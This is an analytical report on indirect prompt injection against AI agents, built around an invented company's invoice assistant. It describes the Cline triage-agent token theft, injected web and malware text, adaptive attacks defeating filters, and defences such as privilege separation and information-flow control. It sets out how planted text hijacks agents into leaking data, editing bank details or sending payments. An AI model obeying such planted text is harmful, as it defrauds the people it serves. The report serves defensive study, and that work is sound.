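On 21 December 2025, the developers of Cline, an AI coding agent, began using Claude to sort problem reports on GitHub automatically. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. Claude read each one and could run commands on the machine that ran the sorting process.

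The sorting agent had permission to read Cline's code and write to the problem reports, but not to change the code. However, it shared temporary storage with the nightly release process, which held the credentials for publishing new versions. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that an attacker who controlled the sorting agent could use the shared storage to reach those credentials. A list of the agent's own permissions would not have shown this risk. Similarly, the invoice assistant has no permission to send money, but it can edit the file that the payment software reads.

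Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Nobody acted on the report until he made the flaw public 39 days later, on 9 February. Cline then removed the sorting agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed publishing token active. On 17 February, an unauthorised party used that token to release a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours.

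LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may well be lower, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Cline found no malicious code or access to user data, and says that OpenClaw posed no security risk. That last judgement seems generous because, although OpenClaw is legitimate software, the users hadn't agreed to a second agent with full access to their systems.

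The token was probably stolen through injected text, but this is less certain than the headlines suggest. Cline's account describes the flaw and the stolen token without stating outright that one led to the other. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test material before Khan published it, then used the injection flaw to steal the credentials. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan denies testing on Cline's own repository and says the tests used a copy.

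Cline released a clean version the same day and revoked the token. It has since stopped using long-lived publishing tokens, and each new version carries a cryptographic record of its source code and how it was built. Any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. Cline admits that the old arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning that any of them could have run commands on the sorting machine.

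### Is criminal use now documented?

Most of the evidence on unauthorised extraction and misuse of permissions concerns attempts. All 11 prompt injection cases that Marchal and colleagues found up to March 2024 were demonstrations or tests. Researchers still find most of the published flaws, including those reported by 0DIN and Manifold in July 2026 and one in Amazon's coding tool Kiro, which The Hacker News covered in August in *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026). Crafted content in a project could make Kiro leak sensitive data once the user opened the project and sent the agent a message.

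Attackers have now begun to use indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection. If those tools spread, attackers will need less skill, as happened with other kinds of cybercrime.

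In October the company Forever Security described an attempt to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package through an instruction file in a Downloads folder. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) covers this attempt and a tampered copy of a Claude Code extension that was available for about 11 hours. The tampered extension is a conventional supply-chain attack, and nothing published about it points to prompt injection. Incidents like these can easily be counted together because both involve AI coding tools.

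Hackers working for governments, or groups close to them, have also used prompt injection against defenders. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes text placed inside a malicious script and aimed at the AI systems that defenders use to examine such code. The group was trying to avoid analysis, so this was an attack on an output and a safeguard. It took no data or money from the AI system.

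Planted text on a website proves that someone attempted an attack, but it is little evidence of whether any agent made a payment. Of these cases, only Cline's has a confirmed effect on users, and that effect was mild because the attacker chose a harmless program. The same access could have delivered a harmful one. The register should not treat an attack on the invoice assistant as hypothetical, but there is still no sound basis for a figure such as "one successful attack every two years".

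The ease of attempting an attack may matter more than the number of known victims. A criminal can put the same text on hundreds of pages or in thousands of invoices without knowing which recipients use an AI assistant, so the invented company could be attacked even if nobody chose it as a target.

### The three conditions at the invented company

The invoice assistant meets all of Willison's conditions, and none is there by accident.

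| Condition | Where the assistant meets it | What the company could change | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | 10,000 invoices a month, plus suppliers' emails and letters | Accept invoices only as fixed fields of numbers and codes | Small suppliers who send PDFs |
| Private data | Price files and contracts for every supplier | Open only the records of the supplier on the current invoice | Comparisons between suppliers |
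| Route outward | Replies to suppliers, links in its summaries, notes on a supplier portal | Send fixed wording to addresses already on file; show summaries as plain text; block notes on the portal | Tailored replies to queries |

Untrusted input is the hardest to remove, since the assistant's task is to read invoices. Even fixed fields would need care, because a "description" field would still accept free text.

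Limiting the assistant's access to private data is more promising. To match an invoice, the assistant needs only the orders and contract of the supplier who sent it. If it can open nothing else, a leak to an honest supplier's address would at worst reveal prices that the supplier already knows. A criminal using a stolen mailbox would learn more, but only about one supplier. Ordinary software should use the purchase order number to choose which records to open, then check that the order belongs to the supplier who sent the invoice. Otherwise a false order number would open another supplier's file.

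Limits on file access could fail if the assistant processes invoices in batches of 40, with one session for each batch. The text of each invoice would stay in its context while it read the rest. An instruction in the thirtieth could then extract prices from the first 29, even though the assistant has no permission to open those suppliers' files. The company should start a new session for every invoice, with no memory carried over.

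Closing the routes would cost least, as long as the company finds them all. Most replies to suppliers confirm receipt or ask for a missing order number, so fixed wording is enough for those, and a clerk can write the rest.

Closing the routes makes the price leak in the company's register much less likely, but it doesn't change the risk of an overwritten supplier record or an unauthorised payment. To reduce those risks, the company has to limit what the assistant can change. The assistant doesn't need permission to edit bank details in order to match invoices, and a clerk could enter the few genuine changes each week after phoning the supplier. The assistant can keep drafting payments, provided that ordinary software accepts a draft only when it matches an approved invoice and the account number on file.

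## Filtering and marking untrusted input

Input filtering aims to stop the model from following an injection by detecting, removing or marking suspect content before the model acts on it. This differs from removing the assistant's permissions, which limits what an injection can do after the model has followed it. A company can usually buy or add filtering without changing how its staff work, so many managers think of it first. The options range from a list of banned phrases, which a developer could write in an afternoon, to retraining the model.

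### Blocking known phrases

The simplest filter is a blocklist of phrases from earlier attacks, which rejects any document that contains one. It takes almost no compute, always gives the same result for the same document, and is short enough for an auditor to read.

David C advises being wary of this technique because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. The list is also always out of date, since a phrase can be added only after someone notices an attack that used it. Filtering this way also blocks some honest documents. If the invented company hires a firm to test its AI systems, the firm's invoice might well quote a blocked phrase from the tests.

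Any filter also has to read the same text as the model. If it scans a picture of the page while the assistant reads the PDF's text layer, it will miss any text that isn't visible on the page. The company could use this difference to flag every invoice that contains text a person can't see. Rephrasing an injection wouldn't get round that rule, but making it visible would.

### Classifying content with a second model

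A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case "injection" and "harmless". Developers usually train a small language model on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. The classifier scores each document, and ordinary software blocks any that score above a threshold. Some products use a full-sized language model as the judge instead, which detects subtler attacks but adds the cost and delay of another model call. Of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 11 were detection filters of one kind or the other.

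The main drawback is false alarms. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate invoices, and suppliers' letters are full of instructions, such as to quote an order number or use a new address. One classifier, PIGuard, comes with a set of harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks, which buyers can use to measure false alarms.

Another design removes the suspicious passage and keeps the rest of the document. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes DataFilter, a tool that uses both the user's request and the document to decide what to remove. The invoice could then go ahead without waiting for a clerk. But if the tool deleted a genuine payment term, the error would be harder to notice than a blocked invoice.

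Both designs miss text that looks ordinary. An honest supplier and a thief could use identical words to ask for a change of bank account, so no classifier could distinguish the two requests by wording alone. Copty and colleagues therefore give the detector a profile of the agent's purpose, including its permitted tasks, tools and data. On more than 10,000 recorded agent runs, a detector that compared the agent's behaviour with this profile reached an AUROC of 0.949, against 0.843 for one without it. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5.

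A profile would help against an injected instruction to email a price list, because the invoice assistant never needs to do that to match invoices. It would help less against a false account number, as long as the assistant's job includes editing supplier records.

### Marking untrusted passages

Marking lets every document through but changes its presentation so that the model can more easily distinguish it from the operator's instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the document. Datamarking puts one between all the words, usually in place of the spaces. Encoding converts the whole document into another format, such as base64, which a capable model can read without help. In each version, the system prompt explains the marking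 and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked document.

The researchers wrote 1,000 documents, each with an instruction to reply with a single keyword, and asked models of the GPT-3 to GPT-4 generation to summarise them or answer questions about them. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacks succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence, and delimiting roughly halved that rate. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% for summaries and 8% for questions, and encoding reduced it to 0% and 1.8%.

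Datamarking didn't reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on four standard language tests. Encoding reduced it sharply, but GPT-4 performed well on encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. Marking adds little running time. When Wang and colleagues timed several defences, an agent that used delimiters took no longer than one with no defence.

Hines and colleagues don't recommend delimiting alone, because an attacker who learned the symbols could insert their own. There is also some doubt about why marking works. They designed it to signal continuously where text came from. Google's engineers tried a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to the markers breaking up the attack's tokens, which makes the model less likely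 to interpret it as an instruction. If so, the model isn't really learning which text to distrust, and the defence would probably be weaker in some languages. A company with foreign suppliers should test marking on invoices in each language it receives.

### Sending data through a separate channel

StruQ, short for "structured queries", is based on the fix for SQL injection. Ordinary software at the front of the system puts the operator's instructions in one channel and the document in another. The developers fine-tune the model to follow instructions only from the first channel.

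The sorting is reliable because the software can tell which text came from an invoice. The model is the weak part, because it still receives both channels as one sequence of tokens and relies on training to ignore instructions in the document.

The company also needs a model with this training. It can't retrain a model it rents, and switching to a smaller one it can train might cause more errors in matching invoices. Wang and colleagues count 41 defences, of which four require replacing the model and 22 work as add-ons outside the agent.

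### Training a model to rank its instructions

Model developers can also train a model to rank its sources of instructions, in what OpenAI calls a chain of command. In an instruction hierarchy, the model learns from examples of conflicting instructions to prefer the operator's instructions over the user's, and both over anything in a tool result.

SecAlign trains on pairs of answers to the same input $x$, which contains an injected instruction. One answer, $y_{\text{task}}$, does what the user asked, and the other, $y_{\text{inj}}$, does what the injection asked. Training increases the ratio

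$$\frac{P(y_{\text{task}} \mid x)}{P(y_{\text{inj}} \mid x)}$$

so the model becomes much more likely to do the authorised task. The ratio can become very large for inputs like those in training, but nothing fixes it at a safe level for inputs that look different.

This kind of defence costs a company that rents its model almost nothing, because the model's maker pays for the training and the customer needs no extra software. It also does not slow the model's answers. However, a ranking of instructions applies only to text that the model treats as an instruction. A false statement that a contract allows a price rise does not contradict any instruction from the operator, so the ranking provides no basis for discounting it.

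Strict ranking can also interfere with legitimate work. If a clerk asks the assistant to follow the payment schedule in a contract, the assistant has to take directions from a document. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 defences, across all types, couldn't support tasks where the agent's next step properly depends on what it has just read.

### AgentDojo and the early results

*AgentDojo*, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), is a more realistic test of agents than checking whether a model prints a keyword. It simulates four workplaces: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The agent receives one of 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill. The test places text with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account, somewhere in the material the agent reads. Pairing tasks with goals gave 629 security cases in the first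 version, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number at more than 900.

Ordinary code then checks the simulated workplace for whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, since an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. They report how many tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is met. The first figure matters to a buyer because an agent could resist every attack by refusing to read anything.

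Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that the best agents completed less than 66% of the test tasks even without an attack. Attacks against the best performers succeeded less than 25% of the time. Adding a detector lowered that rate to 8%, but its many false alarms made the agent much less useful. Repeating the user's request after each tool result also worked well, but the researchers doubted that it would withstand an adaptive attack, a test attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

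### What adaptive attacks did to these defences

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), in which they attacked 12 defences in this way, ten for prompt injection and two for jailbreaking. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12. The original evaluations had found rates near zero for most of the defences.

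Their attack on StruQ succeeded in every case they tried. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection. The adaptive attack raised that rate to 96%. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a widely used model at the time, with no defence and with five defences that a company could add from outside the model.

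| Defence added to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of AgentDojo's fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (Google's commercial filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

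PIGuard did best on security, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. It is unclear how much of its protection would remain if someone tuned it to raise a tolerable number of false alarms.

Two of the 12 defences relied on a check that the attacker was assumed not to know about. One, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls anyway. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time against one model when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% when they did. Secrecy therefore helped a little, but MELON nearly doubled the running time when Wang and colleagues measured it.

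Nasr and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker, because they wanted to test whether a defence could hold, not how hard it was to break. Their automated attack had up to 800 tries at each case and received the detector's confidence score after each one, while an attacker who emails an invoice may never learn what happened to it. But the automated attack rarely needed all 800 tries. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting, the median success came after 14. More than 500 people also took part in a competition, with less information than the automated attack had, and every challenge was beaten by at least one of them.

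With GPT-5 Mini, AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded, and spotlighting reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would have closed this gap. They left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic for agents at the time, so the results don't cover the tasks most like an accounts department's work.

When a defence blocks most of a fixed set of old attacks, a buyer can conclude very little about how well it will work against an attacker who adapts to it. Even a good result in an adaptive test shows only that those testers failed to break the defence.

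### How well current models resist

The models in that study are at least a year old, and developers have since improved resistance to prompt injection considerably. They publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These results mean little without the number of attempts the attacker was allowed.

VentureBeat reports test results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Because the same model's exposure can vary this much, a company should look for the test setting closest to its own. An assistant that clicks through suppliers' web portals is more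 like the model operating a computer through its screen.

By June, Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5, was reporting a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The figure for the earlier Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. Before relying on such a number, a buyer should ask what it is a percentage of. If it is the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 attempts, about one in 244 fell. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and every attempt had the same independent chance, then the probability of at least one success in 200 would be

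$$1 - (1 - 0.0041)^{200} \approx 56\%$$

In practice the second figure would be lower, because some tasks are much harder to hijack than others. A single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. Independent attempts at that rate would have broken almost every case within 20 tries, but more than a fifth of cases survived 200.

In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described GPT-5.6 as strong against direct injection but weaker against attacks that came through tools and outside content, which is how an invoice arrives. In late September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card.

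The Opus 5.5 card also shows why a buyer shouldn't treat "safety" as one quality. The model resisted injection well but refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. For an assistant that reads strangers' invoices for honest clerks, resistance to injection matters more. The newest Claude models came out in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section of their card on prompt injection in agents. A company that uses these models should start with that section rather than with figures for an older model.

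### Which consequences the tests cover

Most of these results count hijacked actions, such as sending an email, which code can easily check. So a defence with an excellent score may never have been tested against some of the consequences in the invented company's register.

| Consequence | What the main tests measure | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| False summary | Hines and colleagues: whether the model returns a keyword | Plausible summaries with one wrong fact |
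| Skipped safeguard | AgentDojo: whether the forbidden action happened | Whether the agent made a check that the operator required |
| Corrupted or poisoned data | AgentDojo: changes to records during one task | Text that stays in a store or memory and acts in a later session |
| Extraction | AgentDojo: private data sent to the attacker | Most routes that don't involve a tool call, such as links in an answer |
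| Unauthorised action | AgentDojo: payments, bookings and messages | Little, although Nasr and colleagues skipped the banking tasks |

False summaries are the largest gap. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection may aim only to alter a result, as when a hotel's listing tells the agent to recommend that hotel. The agent then does what the user asked, with no unusual tool call to detect, and the attack still succeeds. An injection that made a summary report a £2,400 invoice as matching a £2,000 order would be the same kind of attack.

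Wang and colleagues built the AgentPI test partly to fill this gap. It includes attacks that corrupt a calculation, and attacks in which the agent chooses the right tool but fills in the wrong value, such as a fraudulent account number. None of the defences they tried, which included delimiters and repeating the user's request, gave much protection against either. They tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so current models may do better. The results are still worrying for the invented company, because a wrong account number in an otherwise normal update is the most expensive entry in its register.

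AgentDojo doesn't cover poisoned stores and memories either, because the harm comes in a later session. Dash and colleagues and Kumar and Sahaym did test filters against them, and the filters performed poorly. Copty and colleagues mention a broader test, Agent Security Bench, that includes memory poisoning. A buyer could ask vendors for their results on it.

Defences against leaks are as scarce as tests for them. All 41 defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed are designed to protect integrity, in the broad sense of keeping the agent to its task. Only 17 are also designed to protect confidentiality. Of those, 15 control the agent's actions from outside, and the other two are among the 25 defences that work on text or on the model itself. None of the 41 protects availability, for example against text that sends an agent into an endless loop.

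Even for hijacked actions, older tests may overstate how well a filter works, because few of their documents contain instructions that an agent should follow. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a newer test, AgentDyn, that includes helpful instructions from third parties. Suppliers' emails contain many such instructions, so results on AgentDyn should better indicate how many legitimate invoices a filter would block.

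### One malicious invoice in 10,000

Suppose the invented company buys a filter that catches 95% of malicious invoices and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The company receives 10,000 invoices in a month, and one of them is malicious.

The filter will probably catch it. It will also flag 1% of the other 9,999, which is about 100 honest invoices. The probability that a flagged invoice is malicious is

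$$\frac{0.95 \times 1}{0.95 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 9{,}999} = \frac{0.95}{100.94} \approx 0.94\%$$

A clerk who opens a flagged invoice will therefore find nothing wrong more than 99 times in 100. At five minutes each, checking them all takes about eight hours a month, which is manageable for the company. The greater danger is that the clerk starts approving flagged invoices without looking after the first few dozen false alarms. The filter would still flag 95% of attacks, but the clerk would let them through.

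Even if the filter caught every malicious invoice, the probability that a flagged invoice is malicious would rise only to 0.99%. For half of the flags to be correct, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000.

The company can do much better by using the filter where attacks are more concentrated. Suppose 20 invoices a month lead to a change of bank details, and the malicious one is among them. At the same error rates, the filter would raise 0.19 false alarms a month in this group, and a flagged invoice would have an 83% chance of being malicious. That is probably too optimistic, because letters about new bank accounts contain more instructions than most invoices and will set off more false alarms. But even with a false-alarm rate of 10%, one flag in three would be genuine. The company could send those flags to a person immediately and only log the rest, although it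 would then respond more slowly to invoices designed to cause a false summary or a leak.

These calculations hold only for an attacker who hasn't adapted to the filter. If the attacker adjusts the text until the filter misses it, the detection rate falls towards zero, but the filter still raises the same 100 false alarms.

### Filters as a cheap layer

Filtering and marking can still be worth using. David C objects to blocking known phrases and to products that claim to stop the attack, but he accepts that marking can make an attack harder. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried and still call detectors "useful—but limited", because they block some unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install.

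Crude attacks deserve some attention because they are easy to send. A criminal who puts the same old text in thousands of invoices isn't adapting it to any filter, so a classifier trained on known attacks may well stop it. Spotlighting and a model trained to rank instructions add little overhead. The company should still have a person review blocked invoices, or honest suppliers will go unpaid when the classifier blocks theirs by mistake.

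Alerts may be more useful than blocking. The company's register has no figure for how often anyone attempts an injection. Confirmed alerts would begin to supply one, although they would miss the more skilful attempts. David C notes that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal it early. A flagged invoice followed by a failed attempt to edit a supplier's record is much stronger evidence than either event alone, and it justifies searching the month's other invoices for the same text.

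The main danger of a filter is that it makes managers comfortable enough to give the assistant more power. Suppose an injected invoice succeeds 10% of the time and costs the company £25,000 when it does, for an expected loss of £2,500 per injected invoice. A filter that cuts the success rate to 2% reduces the expected loss to £500. If that result persuades the finance director to let the assistant handle the largest suppliers' £300,000 invoices, the expected loss rises to £6,000, which is more than the £2,500 the company faced before it bought the filter.

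## Separating privileges and tracking where data came from

No filter catches every injection, so a second group of controls limits what can happen when the model follows planted text. Privilege separation divides the system so that the part that reads untrusted input cannot use powerful tools. Information-flow control labels data by its source and blocks actions that depend on data with the wrong label. The designs range from removing one tool to rebuilding the whole agent, and the stricter ones usually block more legitimate work.

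### Fewer tools and narrower permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its task needs. For example, the invoice assistant would lose its permission to edit bank details.

A fixed set of permissions has to cover everything the assistant ever does, so it tends to be broad. A tool filter narrows it for each task. Before the assistant opens any document, a model reads the clerk's request and picks the tools the task needs, and ordinary software removes the rest. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a tool filter in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, with GPT-4o as the model. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 20 times against one with the filter.

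The filter can't help when the attacker needs the same tool as the clerk does. An assistant that drafts payments has to keep its payment tool, and the filter doesn't control which account number the assistant enters.

### Approval by a person

An approval gate holds an action until a person agrees to it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GitHub Copilot Chat in the code editor Visual Studio Code. Copilot Chat calls read-only tools without asking, but needs the user's approval to call any others.

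A gate can stop an attack even when planted text fully controls the model, but only if the approver notices something wrong. Approvers who see almost nothing but legitimate requests may stop checking closely, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. A clerk who had to approve every draft payment, at about 60 invoices per working hour, would make about one decision a minute all day. If the company required approval only for the 20 or so changes of bank details each month, the clerk would make about one decision per working day.

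A person can also endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email with a ten-item to-do list. Approving each action would take ten decisions, while endorsing the email takes one, after which the agent treats the email as trusted. This would be risky for invoices, because a clerk who looks at the page and endorses the PDF also endorses any text that doesn't show on the page. If the company allowed endorsement at all, the clerk should see a plain-text copy of everything the model will read.

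### Two models with separate jobs

In April 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. The privileged model takes the clerk's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, but has no tools. Suppose a clerk asks for a summary of a supplier's letter:

1. The privileged model asks ordinary software to fetch the letter. The software stores it and returns only a name, such as "letter 1".
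2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarise letter 1. The software stores the result as "summary 1".
3. The privileged model tells the software to show summary 1 to the clerk.

The privileged model has not received any of the letter's text, so text planted in the letter can corrupt the summary but can't start a payment.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a looser version in March 2026. One agent read emails and wrote a summary, and a second agent read the summary and could send email. The attacks came from a Microsoft contest in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Of 22,899 distinct attacks, 649 worked on a single agent running GPT-5 Mini. Cheng and Tsao tried those 649 on three defended designs. "Structured formatting" here means putting the summary into fixed fields, such as sender, subject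 and action items.

| Design | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 | 100%, because the researchers chose attacks that had worked |
| One agent with structured formatting | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with structured formatting | 0 | 0% |

Separating the agents clearly accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. It is less clear whether structured formatting reduced them further, because the difference between two successes and none in 649 attempts could be due to chance. Even zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5% for attacks of this kind.

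Cheng and Tsao call the defence structural, meaning that it holds whatever the model does. That is true of the first agent, which has no tool for sending email, but less true of the second, which can send email and reads text that an attacker has influenced. Planted content still reached 63.7% of the summaries in the full design, and the second agent happened not to act on it. The study didn't test any attacks written to survive being summarised. It also doesn't report how many ordinary tasks the two agents completed. Some of the improvement may be luck, since an attack that worked once on an undefended agent could fail on a second try.

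### Limiting what can pass between the models

A strict Dual LLM system can't act on what a document says, because the privileged model never receives its contents. A coding agent built this way would have to fix a bug without reading the bug report. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model pass on a few kinds of data: whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these can contain an instruction. The researchers also keep lists of these values short, so that nobody can encode a message as a series of numbers.

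They built three agents, each with and without the restriction.

| Agent | What the quarantined model passes on | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the restriction | Attack success, without and with the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review | 21.8% and 22.4% | 31.7% and 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | Time slots from a fixed list | 90% and 91% | 63% and 0% |
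| Bug fixing | File numbers, line numbers and categories of bug | 68.3% and 45% | 98.9% and 0% |

The restriction did not reduce success where a few numbers could replace the text. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often, because the wording of a bug report often contains the clue to the repair. Matching invoices is more like scheduling, since it depends mostly on an order number and a total.

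Costa and colleagues use a similar restriction and rank the types by how much information each can carry. A choice among $k$ options carries at most

$$\log_2 k \text{ bits}$$

so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among three actions about 1.6. A UK bank account number has eight digits, which allows $10^8$ possibilities, or about 27 bits. That is far too little for an instruction, and an account number is a whole number, so Jacob and colleagues' list of types would let it through. It is still enough to send every payment to a thief. The company should therefore keep account numbers off the list of things the quarantined model may pass on, and have the payment software use the number already on file.

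### Rules for each tool call

A tool policy is a set of rules that ordinary code checks before every tool call. In Shi, He and colleagues' *Progent* (2025), each rule specifies a tool and the conditions its arguments must meet. The invented company could allow a draft payment only when the account number matches the one on file and the amount does not exceed the purchase order. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an explanation so that the agent can continue with its task.

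Writing separate rules for every request would be impractical, so a model writes the first set, called $P$, from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. As the agent learns more, the model may propose a new set, $P'$. This is the weak point, because by now the model may have read planted text. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that works out exactly which calls a set of rules allows. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, the new rules take effect automatically only when

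$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

That is, the new rules can remove permissions but not add any. Anything wider needs approval.

With GPT-4o as the model, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for wider rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first rules and each request to widen them, the rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of updates needed that review. That is much less work than approving every action, although a clerk may find it harder to judge a rule about tool arguments than to judge a payment.

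### The integrity rule

Tool policies check what is in a call, such as the account number, while information-flow control also checks where it came from. Its integrity rule needs two labels, with trusted ranking above untrusted. When a program or a model produces a result $z$ from inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$, the result takes the lowest label among them:

$$\ell(z) = \min\big(\ell(x_1), \ldots, \ell(x_n)\big)$$

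A sensitive action $a$ then runs only if the decision to call it, and each argument that matters, has at least the label that the action requires:

$$\min\big(\ell(\text{decision}), \ell(\text{arguments})\big) \geq \text{required}(a)$$

Costa and colleagues write the order the other way up, with untrusted data at the top, but the rule is the same.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Dorothy Denning and Kenneth Biba. In 1976, Denning described how labels with a fixed order can follow data through a computation. Biba's 1977 report applied levels of trust to integrity. In his model, a program that reads data below its own level drops to that level, and a program may not write to anything above its level. An agent needs both rules because the first records that an invoice has influenced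 the model, and the second stops the influenced model from changing a supplier record.

The table shows how the invoice assistant handles one invoice that contains planted text. The company does owe the £2,000. Drafting a payment and editing a supplier record both require the trusted label.

| Step | Label of the step | Label of the model's context afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk asks the assistant to process the invoice | Trusted | Trusted | Runs |
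| The assistant opens the purchase order for £2,000 | Trusted | Trusted | Runs |
| It opens the supplier's PDF | Untrusted | Untrusted | Runs, because reading is not a sensitive action |
| It writes a summary for the clerk | Untrusted | Untrusted | Runs |
| It tries to replace the account number, as the planted text asks | Untrusted | Untrusted | Blocked |
| It tries to draft the £2,000 payment to the account on file | Untrusted | Untrusted | Blocked |

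The last step fails because the context now contains the PDF, and the minimum of trusted, trusted and untrusted is untrusted. An invoice with no planted text would get the same result, since the rule doesn't depend on what the PDF says. In this simple form, the rule would block the fraud and also every legitimate payment the assistant drafts after reading an invoice.

Changing the order of the steps might help in some cases. The assistant could draft the payment from the purchase order and the company's own delivery record, and only then open the invoice as a cross-check. That would work for goods the company has ordered and counted, but not for a phone bill.

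### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other colleagues published in 2025, keeps the invoice out of the planning. A privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program from the clerk's request alone, before the system reads any untrusted data. A plan for the invoice might be to extract the order number and total, look up the order, and draft a payment if the totals match. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks both before each tool call. Planted text can still change the total that the quarantined model extracts, but it can't add a step to the plan.

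According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the kinds of injection it was designed to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens. CaMeL's developers showed two ways in which information could leak through side effects of running the plan, such as an error that an attacker triggers. A larger practical difficulty is that the plan can't change in response to what the system reads. For example, CaMeL can't plan in advance if a clerk asks it to do whatever a customer's email requests.

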